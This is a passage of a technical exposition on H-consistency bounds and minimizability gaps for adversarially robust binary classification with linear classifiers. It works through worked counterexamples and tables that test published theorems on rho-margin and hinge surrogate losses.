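Both hypotheses are restrictive. Zero robust error excludes label noise, and in high dimensions a linear classifier rarely achieves it on real data. For $\mathcal H_{\text{unit}}$ the paper relaxes the requirement to the condition that some linear function matches the best robust error of any function. Its proof treats the adversarial loss as the margin loss that is 1 when $y\,h(x)\le\gamma$. Under this loss, the best error of any function is the average of $\min\{\eta(x),1-\eta(x)\}$, which is the unavoidable error from label noise. The relaxed condition therefore allows noise, provided that some linear classifier has no robust error beyond this average.

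Awasthi and colleagues also state the theorem for supremum-based surrogates, but keep the condition on the plain risk $R_\Phi$. The following two-point example shows that this version is false as stated (own calculation). Let $\gamma=0.1$, $x_1=(0.11,\,0.994)$ with probability 0.8 and $x_2=(0.11,\,-0.994)$ with probability 0.2, both with label $+1$, and use the $\rho$-margin loss with $\rho=0.11$. The classifier $w=(1,0)$ scores 0.11 on both inputs. Its robust error and plain $\rho$-margin risk are both zero, the lowest value possible for any function, so the theorem's hypotheses hold. However, any classifier that is robustly correct on both inputs has robust margins below 0.02, and therefore a supremum-based surrogate risk above 0.81. The classifier $w=x_1$ has a surrogate risk of only 0.2, so the minimisers of the surrogate have a robust error of 0.2, even though zero is attainable.

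The published proof has a gap where it uses the optimality of $h^*$ at perturbed inputs. The hypothesis guarantees optimality only at inputs that the distribution produces, but the attacker can move $x$ to places where no data occur. The theorem holds if the condition is stated for the supremum-based risk, meaning that some $h^*\in\mathcal H$ attains the lowest conditional value of $\tilde\Phi$ at almost every input. For the $\rho$-margin loss on noiseless data, it is enough that some member of $\mathcal H$ has a robust margin of at least $\rho$ on almost every example. The lowest surrogate risk in the class is then zero, and the inequality $R_\gamma(h)\le R_{\tilde\Phi}(h)$ gives consistency without calibration.

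## The H-consistency bound and the minimizability gap

Consistency gives no figure for the robust estimation error of the one classifier at which training stops, and the speed of convergence may differ from one distribution to the next. In 2022 Awasthi and colleagues replaced the limit by an inequality. For a set $\mathcal P$ of distributions, an H-consistency bound has the form

$$R_{\ell_2}(h)-R^*_{\ell_2}(\mathcal H)\ \le\ f\big(R_{\ell_1}(h)-R^*_{\ell_1}(\mathcal H)\big)\quad\text{for every } h\in\mathcal H \text{ and every distribution in }\mathcal P,\tag{3}$$

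where $f$ is a non-decreasing function with nonnegative values. The bound is distribution-independent if $\mathcal P$ contains all distributions. With $f(t)=2t$, for example, any classifier in $\mathcal H$ whose surrogate estimation error is 0.01 has a target estimation error of at most 0.02, however the learner found it.

The constant function $f=1$ always satisfies (3), because the adversarial loss never exceeds 1, but the resulting bound is uninformative. The usefulness of (3) depends on how small $f$ is near zero. If $f(0)=0$ and $f$ is continuous at zero, (3) implies consistency, because the right side tends to zero whenever the surrogate estimation error does.

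### What an excess-error bound charges

Bounds of this kind are older for the class of all measurable functions, where they are known as excess-error bounds. Zhang in 2004, and Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe in 2006, proved them for ordinary classification. For the logistic loss and the ordinary zero-one loss $\ell_{0-1}$, Zhong quotes the form

$$R_{\ell_{0-1}}(h)-R^*_{\ell_{0-1}}(\mathcal H_{\text{all}})\ \le\ \sqrt{2\,\big(R_{\log}(h)-R^*_{\log}(\mathcal H_{\text{all}})\big)}.$$

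This holds for every function, including the members of a small class. But a learner confined to $\mathcal H$ can reduce only the surrogate estimation error, while the square root also contains the surrogate's approximation error. Write $A_\ell=R^*_\ell(\mathcal H)-R^*_\ell(\mathcal H_{\text{all}})$ for the approximation error. From an excess-error bound the learner gets

$$R_{\ell_2}(h)-R^*_{\ell_2}(\mathcal H_{\text{all}})\le f\big(R_{\ell_1}(h)-R^*_{\ell_1}(\mathcal H)+A_{\ell_1}\big),$$

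and from (3)

$$R_{\ell_2}(h)-R^*_{\ell_2}(\mathcal H_{\text{all}})\le f\big(R_{\ell_1}(h)-R^*_{\ell_1}(\mathcal H)\big)+A_{\ell_2}.$$

Suppose both approximation errors are 0.02 and the learner minimises the surrogate perfectly. With the square-root function above, the first inequality allows an excess error of $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$. The second would allow only 0.02 if it held with the same $f$.

### From a regret inequality to a risk inequality

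Proofs of H-consistency bounds start, like calibration, from a single input. Write

$$\Delta C_\ell(h,x)=C_\ell(h,x,\eta(x))-C^*_\ell(x,\eta(x))$$

for the conditional regret. Its average over $x$ equals the estimation error only when equation (1) holds. The difference between the two is the minimizability gap,

$$M_\ell(\mathcal H)=R^*_\ell(\mathcal H)-\mathbb E_x\big[C^*_\ell(x,\eta(x))\big],$$

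which is the amount by which equation (1) fails. Adding and subtracting $R^*_\ell(\mathcal H)$ gives

$$\mathbb E_x[\Delta C_\ell(h,x)]=R_\ell(h)-R^*_\ell(\mathcal H)+M_\ell(\mathcal H).\tag{4}$$

The general theorem of Awasthi and colleagues turns an inequality between regrets into one between risks. Suppose a convex function $\Psi$ on $[0,\infty)$ satisfies

$$\Psi\big(\Delta C_{\ell_2}(h,x)\big)\le\Delta C_{\ell_1}(h,x)\quad\text{for all } h\in\mathcal H \text{ and all } x.$$

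Then, for every $h\in\mathcal H$,

$$\Psi\big(R_{\ell_2}(h)-R^*_{\ell_2}(\mathcal H)+M_{\ell_2}(\mathcal H)\big)\ \le\ R_{\ell_1}(h)-R^*_{\ell_1}(\mathcal H)+M_{\ell_1}(\mathcal H).\tag{5}$$

By (4), the argument of $\Psi$ on the left is the average target regret and the right side is the average surrogate regret, so the proof is one line:

$$\Psi\big(\mathbb E_x[\Delta C_{\ell_2}(h,x)]\big)\ \le\ \mathbb E_x\big[\Psi(\Delta C_{\ell_2}(h,x))\big]\ \le\ \mathbb E_x[\Delta C_{\ell_1}(h,x)].$$

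The first step follows from Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, and the second follows from the hypothesis.

Without convexity, (5) can fail (own example). Take $\Psi(t)=\sqrt t$, which is not convex, and let both regrets be 1 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the others. The hypothesis holds at every input, and both average regrets are 0.01. The left side of (5) is then $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$, ten times the right side.

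A second version of the theorem has a concave function on the other side. If $\Delta C_{\ell_2}\le\Gamma(\Delta C_{\ell_1})$ everywhere, the same argument gives

$$R_{\ell_2}(h)-R^*_{\ell_2}(\mathcal H)\ \le\ \Gamma\big(R_{\ell_1}(h)-R^*_{\ell_1}(\mathcal H)+M_{\ell_1}(\mathcal H)\big)-M_{\ell_2}(\mathcal H).\tag{6}$$

When $\Psi$ is increasing and invertible, setting $\Gamma=\Psi^{-1}$ turns (5) into (6). Small target regrets can also be ignored in both versions. If the assumption of (5) is stated with every target regret up to some $\tau$ replaced by zero, and $\Psi(0)\ge0$, the conclusion holds with $\max\{\Psi(0),\Psi(\tau)\}$ added to the right-hand side.

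The hypothesis is stronger than calibration. Calibration allows the threshold $\delta$ to depend on the input and on $\eta$, whereas the hypothesis requires a single $\Psi$ for all inputs, and for all values of $\eta$ if the bound is to be distribution-independent. In return, the conclusion is quantitative. For the adversarial loss and a symmetric class, the hypothesis is manageable to check because the target regret takes at most three values at a given $\eta$.

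### When the gap vanishes

Taking the infimum over $h$ in (4) gives another expression for the gap:

$$M_\ell(\mathcal H)=\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathbb E_x[\Delta C_\ell(h,x)].$$

The minimizability gap is the lowest average regret in the class, so it is never negative. If some $h^*\in\mathcal H$ attains the lowest risk, the gap is zero exactly when $h^*$ has the lowest conditional risk at almost every input. The gap is always zero for a distribution on a single input.

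For a strictly decreasing loss, this condition is hard to meet even on data without label noise. Suppose there is no attacker, the loss is logistic, and the class's scores range from $-1$ to $1$ at every input. The best conditional score is then 1 at a positive input and $-1$ at a negative one. A member of the class closes the gap only if it takes these values at all inputs, which a function whose score changes gradually does not. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) states more generally that on noiseless data, under mild assumptions, the best classifier must be piecewise constant. The condition is easier to meet with the $\rho$-margin loss, which is flat beyond $\rho$, so all margins of at least $\rho$ give the same loss.

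For the ordinary zero-one loss and the plain margin losses, equation (1) holds over all measurable functions, so the gap there is zero. It follows that in a smaller class the gap is at most the approximation error, as *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (2024) points out:

$$M_\ell(\mathcal H)\ \le\ R^*_\ell(\mathcal H)-\mathbb E_x\big[C^*_{\ell,\text{all}}(x,\eta(x))\big]=R^*_\ell(\mathcal H)-R^*_\ell(\mathcal H_{\text{all}})=A_\ell.$$

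Here $C^*_{\ell,\text{all}}$ is the lowest conditional risk of any function, which is no higher than the lowest in $\mathcal H$.

The minimizability gap can be much smaller than the approximation error. Let the only input be the origin, with label $+1$ and no attacker, and let the linear class have $B=0.5$ (own example). The highest score in the class is 0.5, so its best hinge risk is 0.5, while the best hinge risk over all functions is 0. The approximation error is therefore 0.5, but the gap is 0. The classifier $h=0.5$ makes no error. The excess-error bound of the hinge loss, $f(t)=t$, guarantees only that its error is at most 0.5, whereas inequality (5) guarantees that it is 0.

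This advantage is fairly general in ordinary classification. If the class contains functions of both signs at every input, the lowest conditional zero-one risk is $\min\{\eta,1-\eta\}$ in both $\mathcal H$ and $\mathcal H_{\text{all}}$. The target's gap then equals its approximation error, and the argument of $\Psi$ in (5) is the excess error. So (5) is an excess-error bound with $M_{\ell_1}$ in place of $A_{\ell_1}$. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) makes the same comparison for classifiers that may decline to answer. However, $\Psi$ also depends on the class. For the hinge loss and linear functions without an attacker, Zhong finds $\Psi(t)=\min\{B,1\}\,t$, so with $B=0.5$ the excess error is at most twice the right side of (5).

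For the adversarial loss, equation (1) can fail over all measurable functions too. At each input some constant function has conditional robust risk $\min\{\eta(x),1-\eta(x)\}$, and no function does better. The average of these minima is the unavoidable error from label noise. The gap over all measurable functions is therefore the part of the best possible robust error that does not come from label noise. It arises when the predictions that minimise the conditional robust risk at one input increase it at a neighbouring input. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) likewise observe in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that the adversarial problem does not reduce to minimisation input by input. Awasthi and colleagues describe this gap as strictly positive in general.

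The minimizability gap is zero for some distributions. Suppose the labels have no noise and the distance between the positive and negative inputs exceeds $2\gamma$. Let $f(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest negative input minus the distance to the nearest positive one. Then $f$ is positive on every $\gamma$-ball around a positive input and negative on every $\gamma$-ball around a negative one, so its robust error and the gap are both zero.

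### Two overlapping balls

A distribution on two points shows how the gaps enter the bound (own derivation). The input $x=-0.05$ has label $-1$, $x=0.05$ has label $+1$, and each has probability $\tfrac12$. The radius is $\gamma=0.1$, and the class is $\mathcal H_{\text{lin}}$ with $W=B=1$. The surrogates are the supremum-based $\rho$-margin loss with $\rho=1$ and the supremum-based hinge loss.

These are the two inputs on which equation (1) failed earlier, up to a shift and a swap of labels. The lowest robust error of any function is again $\tfrac12$, and the constant $h=1$ attains it. At each input separately, a constant of the right sign has a conditional risk of 0, so the target gap is $\tfrac12$, both in the linear class and over all measurable functions.

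The linear class is thus as good as the class of all functions here, so its approximation error is 0, but its gap is $\tfrac12$. The gap can therefore exceed the approximation error for the adversarial loss. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) write in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* that gaps vanish when the best risk in the class equals the best risk of any function, but that rule applies to classification without an attacker.

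For the surrogates we need the two robust margins. For $h(x)=wx+b$ they are

$$m_+=0.05\,w+b-0.1|w|,\qquad m_-=0.05\,w-b-0.1|w|,$$

and their sum, $0.1w-0.2|w|$, is never positive. It is zero only for $w=0$.

At least one of the two margins is therefore zero or negative, so the $\rho$-margin loss at that input is 1 and the $\rho$-margin risk is at least $\tfrac12$. The hypothesis $h=1$ has margins of 1 and $-1$ and attains this bound. The best conditional loss at each input alone is 0, so the minimizability gap for the $\rho$-margin loss is $\tfrac12$.

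The hinge risk is at least $\tfrac12\big[(1-m_+)+(1-m_-)\big]\ge1$, and every constant between $-1$ and $1$ attains a risk of 1. The best conditional hinge loss is again 0, so the hinge gap is 1.

Each surrogate is at least as large as the adversarial loss, and all the best conditional risks are 0. At both inputs the target regret is then at most the surrogate regret, so $\Psi(t)=t$ satisfies the hypothesis of the theorem. (The hinge loss owes this to the absence of label noise; in general it needs a limit on the noise, such as Massart's condition.) Inequality (5) becomes

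$$R_\gamma(h)-R^*_\gamma(\mathcal H)+\tfrac12\le R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)-R^*_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(\mathcal H)+\tfrac12$$

for the $\rho$-margin loss, where the gaps cancel, and

$$R_\gamma(h)-R^*_\gamma(\mathcal H)+\tfrac12\le R_{\tilde\Phi_{\text{hinge}}}(h)-R^*_{\tilde\Phi_{\text{hinge}}}(\mathcal H)+1$$

for the hinge loss, where $\tfrac12$ is left over. Four classifiers show the effect.

| Classifier | Robust error | Robust estimation error | $\rho$-margin estimation error | Hinge estimation error |
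|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h=1$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $h=0.5$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| $h=0$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $h(x)=x$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The function $h=0$ minimises the hinge risk but has the worst possible robust error. Since $h=1$ has the same hinge risk, a learner who adds a penalty on the size of $w$ and $b$, as is common, will choose $h=0$. The $\rho$-margin loss distinguishes the two functions, and its minimisers on this distribution have the best robust error in the class, even though equation (1) fails for both the surrogate and the target. The argument from calibration to consistency relies on (1), so it could not have shown this.

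However, the theorem adds little here. By (4), estimation error plus gap equals $R_\ell(h)-\mathbb E_x[C^*_\ell]$, so the best risk in the class drops out of both sides of (5). Since all best conditional risks are 0, (5) reduces to $R_\gamma(h)\le R_{\tilde\Phi}(h)$, which follows directly from $\ell_\gamma\le\tilde\Phi$. Zhong calls such cases, where the surrogate is at least as large as the target and their best conditional risks agree, trivial. He defends them because the resulting bounds can still be the tightest possible.

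### The gap is in the theorem but not in the definition

Definition (3) contains no minimizability gap, while (5) and (6) contain two. If $\Gamma$ is continuous, the right side of (6) tends to $\Gamma(M_{\ell_1})-M_{\ell_2}$ as the surrogate estimation error tends to zero. When this limit is positive, (6) doesn't imply consistency and is not a bound of the form (3) with $f(0)=0$.

A sharper proof could not remove the leftover term, as the two inputs above show when the radius is reduced to $\gamma=0.02$ (own calculation). The balls no longer overlap, and $h(x)=x$ has a robust margin of 0.03 at both inputs, so the best robust error and the target gap are both 0. For any classifier in the class, the two robust margins add up to at most 0.06. A classifier that withstands the attack on both inputs has two positive margins, so with $\rho=1$ its $\rho$-margin risk is at least 0.97. The constant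 $h=1$ has a risk of 0.5, the lowest in the class. Every minimiser of the surrogate therefore has a robust error of $\tfrac12$, although the best in the class is 0.

The same thing happens for two such inputs at $\pm(\gamma+\kappa)$ for any $\rho$, $W$ and $B$, once $\kappa$ is small enough. So for the $\rho$-margin loss and the linear class, any $f$ that satisfies (3) for all distributions has $f(0)\ge\tfrac12$. By the definition alone, the $\rho$-margin loss has no better distribution-independent bound than the hinge loss has on the overlapping balls. Unlike the hinge loss, however, the $\rho$-margin loss satisfies (5) with a useful $\Psi$ for all distributions, and (5) has to include the minimizability gaps.

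The reply of Awasthi and colleagues is that the gap is an inherent property of the class and the distribution, one "that we cannot hope to estimate or minimize". Mao and colleagues make the consequence explicit. A concave $\Gamma$ with $\Gamma(0)\ge0$ satisfies $\Gamma(a+b)\le\Gamma(a)+\Gamma(b)$, so (6) implies

$$R_{\ell_2}(h)-R^*_{\ell_2}(\mathcal H)\ \le\ \Gamma\big(R_{\ell_1}(h)-R^*_{\ell_1}(\mathcal H)\big)+\big[\Gamma(M_{\ell_1}(\mathcal H))-M_{\ell_2}(\mathcal H)\big].$$

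Training can reduce the first term but not the bracket, which is a constant. This gives the weaker guarantee that Awasthi and colleagues call $\epsilon$-consistency. If the $\rho$-margin gap is at most $\epsilon$, the robust estimation error is at most a constant times the surrogate estimation error plus $\epsilon$, where the constant depends on $\rho$ and the class. Their 2021 consistency result for linear functions is the case $\epsilon=0$.

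This reply is right about training, but the learner also chooses the loss, and the gap depends on the loss. With $\gamma=0.02$, the two-point distribution gives the following values (own calculation). The guarantee in the third column equals the surrogate gap because the target gap is 0 and $\Psi(t)=t$.

| $\rho$ | $\rho$-margin gap | Guaranteed robust error of a surrogate minimiser | Actual robust error |
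|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | at most 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | at most 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering $\rho$ to the margin that the class can reach removes the gap. The middle row shows that a positive gap can be harmless, since the bound allows an error of 0.4 but the minimisers make none. Zhong later treats the gap as the main thing that distinguishes one smooth surrogate from another, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a property of the class and the distribution alone.

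The gap is easy to bound from above, so the claim that nobody can estimate it also needs qualifying. Its exact value requires $\eta(x)$ at every input, which a sample rarely reveals. But since losses are nonnegative, (4) gives $M_{\tilde\Phi}(\mathcal H)\le R_{\tilde\Phi}(h)$ for every $h$ in the class, so if a trained classifier has a small surrogate risk, the gap is also small. Its robust error is then small as well, because $R_\gamma(h)\le R_{\tilde\Phi}(h)$. The learner who most needs to know the gap has a high surrogate risk and cannot tell how much of it is label noise.

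Consistency up to $\epsilon$ is also weaker than (6) because it drops the target gap. On the overlapping balls with $\gamma=0.1$, the $\rho$-margin gap is $\tfrac12$, so a perfect surrogate minimiser is guaranteed only a robust estimation error of at most $\tfrac12$, which every classifier in the class achieves. Subtracting the target gap reduces the theorem's bound to 0.

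## The bound for linear classifiers

Inequality (5) becomes a concrete guarantee once a convex function $\Psi$ links the two conditional regrets at every input. For linear classifiers and the supremum-based $\rho$-margin loss, Zhong finds the best possible $\Psi$, a straight line through the origin whose slope depends only on the cap $B$ on the bias and the scale $\rho$ of the loss.

### The largest robust margin at an input

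A linear function has robust margin $w\cdot x+b-\gamma\|w\|_q$ at an input with label $+1$. The bias can add at most $B$ to it. If the weight vector has norm $r$, Hölder's inequality gives $w\cdot x\le r\|x\|_p$, with equality for the right direction of $w$, so the weights add at most $r(\|x\|_p-\gamma)$. When $\|x\|_p>\gamma$, this is largest at $r=W$. When $\|x\|_p\le\gamma$, no weight vector contributes anything positive, and the best choice is $w=0$. The largest robust margin in the class is therefore

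$$\bar m(x)=B+W\max\{\|x\|_p-\gamma,\,0\}.\tag{7}$$

The same value holds for the label $-1$, because the class contains $-h$ whenever it contains $h$.

### The lowest surrogate risk at an input

Let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be the robust margins of $h$ at $x$ for the labels $+1$ and $-1$. Their sum is the lowest score in the ball minus the highest, so it is never positive, and at most one of the margins can exceed zero. The $\rho$-margin loss is 1 whenever the margin is at most zero, so at least one of the two labels has loss 1.

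The lowest conditional risk comes from giving the likelier label the largest possible margin. Write

$$s(x)=\frac{\min\{\bar m(x),\rho\}}{\rho}$$

for the largest amount by which a member of the class can reduce the loss at $x$ below 1. Then

$$C^*_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(x,\eta)=1-\max\{\eta,1-\eta\}\,s(x).\tag{8}$$

For the adversarial loss, the lowest conditional risk is $\min\{\eta,1-\eta\}$ as long as $B>0$, because the class then contains positive and negative constants.

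### Two kinds of mistake with the same exchange rate

Take $\eta\ge\tfrac12$, so that $+1$ is the likelier label. A classifier can fall short of the best robust risk at $x$ in two ways.

- It is zero somewhere in the ball or changes sign there. The attacker then wins for both labels, the robust risk is 1, and the target regret is $1-(1-\eta)=\eta$. Both surrogate losses are also 1, so by (8) the surrogate regret is $\eta\,s(x)$.
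- It is negative on the whole ball. The robust risk is $\eta$ and the target regret is $2\eta-1$. The surrogate loss is 1 for the label $+1$ and at least $1-s(x)$ for the label $-1$, so the surrogate regret is at least $(2\eta-1)\,s(x)$.

In both cases

$$\Delta C_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h,x)\ \ge\ s(x)\,\Delta C_{\ell_\gamma}(h,x),\tag{9}$$

and if $h$ is positive on the whole ball, the right side is zero. The table shows the regrets for $W=1$, $B=0.5$, $\gamma=0.1$, $\rho=1$ and $\eta=0.8$ (own calculation). The last two columns give the target regret, then the surrogate regret.

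| $\Vert x\Vert_p$ | $\bar m(x)$ | $s(x)$ | Lowest surrogate risk | $h=0$ | Best $h$ that is negative on the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.8, 0.40 | 0.6, 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.8, 0.56 | 0.6, 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.8, 0.80 | 0.6, 0.60 |

A bound for all distributions has to hold at the worst input. Since $\bar m(x)\ge B$, with equality within distance $\gamma$ of the origin, the smallest value of $s(x)$ is $\min\{B,\rho\}/\rho$. Zhong gets there through an error transformation, the smaller of two functions that belong to the two kinds of mistake. Here both equal

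$$\Psi(t)=\frac{\min\{B,\rho\}}{\rho}\,t .$$

Putting this $\Psi$ into (5) and solving for the robust estimation error gives the bound, for every $h\in\mathcal H_{\text{lin}}$ and every distribution:

$$R_\gamma(h)-R^*_\gamma(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})\ \le\ \frac{\rho}{\min\{B,\rho\}}\Big(R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)-R^*_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})+M_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})\Big)-M_{\ell_\gamma}(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}}).\tag{10}$$

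By (8), the surrogate gap is

$$M_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})=R^*_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})-\mathbb E_x\big[1-\max\{\eta(x),1-\eta(x)\}\,s(x)\big],$$

and the target gap is the best robust error in the class minus the unavoidable error from label noise, which is the average of $\min\{\eta(x),1-\eta(x)\}$ over $x$.

### What the factor costs

Suppose that $\rho=1$, both gaps are zero, and training has reached a surrogate estimation error of 0.02.

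| $B$ | Factor | Largest possible robust estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0 | none | no bound |

The factor depends on $B$ and $\rho$ only through the ratio $B/\rho$, because scaling $W$, $B$ and $\rho$ by the same positive constant scales every score in the class by that constant and leaves all the losses unchanged. A learner can therefore reduce the factor to 1 by allowing a larger bias or by lowering $\rho$. Zhong advises choosing $\rho<B$ once $B$ is known.

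The factor does not depend on the attack radius $\gamma$, the cap $W$, the norm $p$ or the dimension. Zhong obtains the same $\Psi$ for the plain $\rho$-margin loss and the ordinary zero-one loss, so the attacker doesn't make the factor worse. This is because the worst inputs for the bound are those where the class relies on constant functions, and an attacker can't change a constant function's score. The radius does affect both gaps.

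The factor is also the constant in the $\epsilon$-consistency guarantee. Awasthi and colleagues showed in 2021 that consistency degrades smoothly when a surrogate only approximately satisfies the minimizability condition. Inequality (10) quantifies this degradation for the linear class.

### Why the bias matters

When $B=0$, no linear function is robustly correct for either label at inputs within distance $\gamma$ of the origin. Every function in the class has a robust risk of 1 there, so the regret is zero and the bound holds. The bound fails because of inputs slightly further out (own derivation). Take a single input of norm $\gamma+\kappa$ with label $+1$. Some linear function classifies it robustly, but with a robust margin of at most $W\kappa$. The function $h=0$ has a robust estimation error of 1 but a surrogate estimation error of only $W\kappa/\rho$ (for $W\kappa\le\rho$), which tends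 to zero with $\kappa$. Both minimizability gaps are zero because there is only one input. No function $\Psi$ that is positive for positive arguments can therefore satisfy (5) for all these distributions. A positive $B$ avoids this because, at every input, some function in the class has a robust margin of at least $B$.

### Inputs away from the origin

The factor in (10) assumes that inputs may lie anywhere in the unit ball. If the distribution keeps them away from the origin, inequality (9) gives more (own derivation). Suppose that $\|x\|_p\ge r$ for almost every $x$, with $r>\gamma$. Then $\bar m(x)\ge B+W(r-\gamma)$, and the argument above gives (10) with the factor

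$$\frac{\rho}{\min\{B+W(r-\gamma),\,\rho\}}.$$

For $\rho=1$, $B=0.1$, $W=2$, $\gamma=0.1$ and $r=0.5$, the factor falls from 10 to $1/0.9\approx1.11$. If $B=0$ and the other values stay the same, the general theorem gives no useful bound, but this version gives a factor of 1.25.

A small example shows how much this can matter. With the same constants, let the inputs be $0.5$ with label $+1$ and $-0.5$ with label $-1$, each with probability $\tfrac12$. The best surrogate risk in the class is 0.2, which $h(x)=2x$ attains. The lowest conditional risk at each input is 0.1, so the surrogate gap is 0.1. The target gap is 0. The classifier $h(x)=1.9x$ has a surrogate risk of 0.24, so its surrogate estimation error is 0.04. Inequality (10) bounds its robust estimation error by $10\times0.14=1.4$, which is vacuous because that error cannot exceed 1. The factor for inputs away from the origin gives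 a bound of about 0.156, while the actual error is 0.

Real data may have a few inputs near the origin, and these need not spoil the bound. If a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs have norm below $r$, their target regret is at most 1 each, so they add at most $\delta$ to the average. Hence

$$R_\gamma(h)-R^*_\gamma(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})+M_{\ell_\gamma}(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})\le\frac{\rho}{\min\{B+W(r-\gamma),\rho\}}\Big(R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)-R^*_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})+M_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})\Big)+\delta .$$

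With the constants above, $\delta=0.01$, and a surrogate estimation error and gap that add up to 0.05, the right side is about 0.066. The general factor of 10 would give 0.5.

### When $B$ is at least $\rho$

Zhong's advice to choose $\rho<B$ leads to a regime where the theorem has little left to prove. If $B\ge\rho$, then $s(x)=1$ at every input, and by (8) the lowest conditional surrogate risk is $1-\max\{\eta,1-\eta\}=\min\{\eta,1-\eta\}$. This is also the lowest conditional robust risk. By (4), estimation error plus gap equals $R_\ell(h)-\mathbb E_x[C^*_\ell]$ for either loss, so (10) becomes

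$$R_\gamma(h)-\mathbb E_x\big[\min\{\eta(x),1-\eta(x)\}\big]\ \le\ R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)-\mathbb E_x\big[\min\{\eta(x),1-\eta(x)\}\big].$$

The averages cancel and leave $R_\gamma(h)\le R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)$, which follows directly from $\ell_\gamma\le\tilde\Phi_\rho$. The bound is therefore trivial for every distribution whenever $B\ge\rho$, including the one in the overlapping-balls example.

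The case $B\ge\rho$ is thus one of Zhong's trivial cases, which he defends because the bound is still optimal. He is right about optimality, and for the linear class one input is enough to prove it (own derivation). If all the probability is on the origin, with $\eta=(1+t)/2$ for some $t$ between 0 and 1, and $h$ is the constant $-B$, then both gaps are zero, the robust estimation error is $2\eta-1=t$, and the surrogate estimation error is exactly $t\min\{B,\rho\}/\rho$. So no $\Psi$ that satisfies (5) for all distributions can be larger than Zhong's at any $t$.

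But this shows only that inequalities of the form (5) cannot do better over all distributions. For $B\ge\rho$, the best inequality of that form is one that the learner already had. What the theorem adds is the calculation that the two lowest conditional risks agree, which allows a more telling way to write the same inequality. The difference between the two gaps is then the difference between the two best risks in the class, so (10) reads

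$$R_\gamma(h)-R^*_\gamma(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})\le\big[R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)-R^*_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})\big]+\big[R^*_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})-R^*_\gamma(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})\big].$$

Training can shrink the first bracket to zero. The second is the amount by which the best surrogate risk in the class exceeds the best robust error, and it determines whether the surrogate is reliable on a given distribution. This gap was 0 in the example with two overlapping balls and $\tfrac12$ in the example with two inputs, $\gamma=0.02$ and $\rho=1$.

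Over all measurable functions, the second bracket is always zero. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) proves this and concludes that the excess robust error is at most the excess $\rho$-margin risk. A direct argument also works (own derivation). Given any function $h$, let $g$ be $\rho$ where $h$ is positive and $-\rho$ elsewhere. Wherever $h$ is robustly correct, $g$ has a robust margin of $\rho$ and a surrogate loss of 0. Everywhere else, the surrogate loss of $g$ is at most 1. Hence $R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(g)\le R_\gamma(h)$, so the best surrogate risk is at most the best robust error.

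A linear function cannot jump from $-\rho$ to $\rho$ in this way. The region where its score lies strictly between these values is a strip of width $2\rho/\|w\|_q$ in the $p$-norm, which is at least $2\rho/W$. Examples whose perturbation balls reach into the strip can have a positive surrogate loss even if the classifier is robustly correct on them. Lowering $\rho$ below $B$ is useful because it narrows the strip, while the factor stays at 1 for every $\rho\le B$.

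### When $B$ is below $\rho$

For $B<\rho$, the lowest conditional risks differ and the averages no longer cancel. Substituting the two gaps into (10) gives

$$R_\gamma(h)\le\frac{\rho}{B}\Big(R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)-\mathbb E_x\big[\max\{\eta(x),1-\eta(x)\}(1-s(x))\big]\Big)-\Big(\frac{\rho}{B}-1\Big)\mathbb E_x\big[\min\{\eta(x),1-\eta(x)\}\big].\tag{11}$$

This bound can be much sharper than $R_\gamma(h)\le R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)$ and does not follow from it. For example, suppose the only input is the origin, with $\eta=0.8$, $B=0.5$ and $\rho=1$ (own calculation). The surrogate risk in the third column is also the bound on the robust error that the inequality gives on its own.

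| Constant classifier | Robust error | Surrogate risk | Bound (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h=0.5$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| $h=0.25$ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| $h=0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $h=-0.5$ | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Inequality (11) is exact for three of the four classifiers. For $h=0.5$, the surrogate risk of 0.6 is the lowest that the class allows, and (11) accounts for this, whereas domination alone shows only that the robust error is at most 0.6.

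For $h=0.25$ the bound is loose because the class contains functions with larger margins. The classifier also belongs to the smaller class with $B=0.25$, for which (11) gives the exact value, 0.2. Zhong suggests the same approach for classification without an attacker, where varying $B$ for a fixed classifier can give a tighter bound.

On data far from the origin, (11) can be worse than domination, because it divides by $B$ even where the class can reach much larger margins. For example, with the two inputs at $\pm0.5$ and $h(x)=1.9x$, (11) gives 1.4, while domination bounds the robust error by 0.24.

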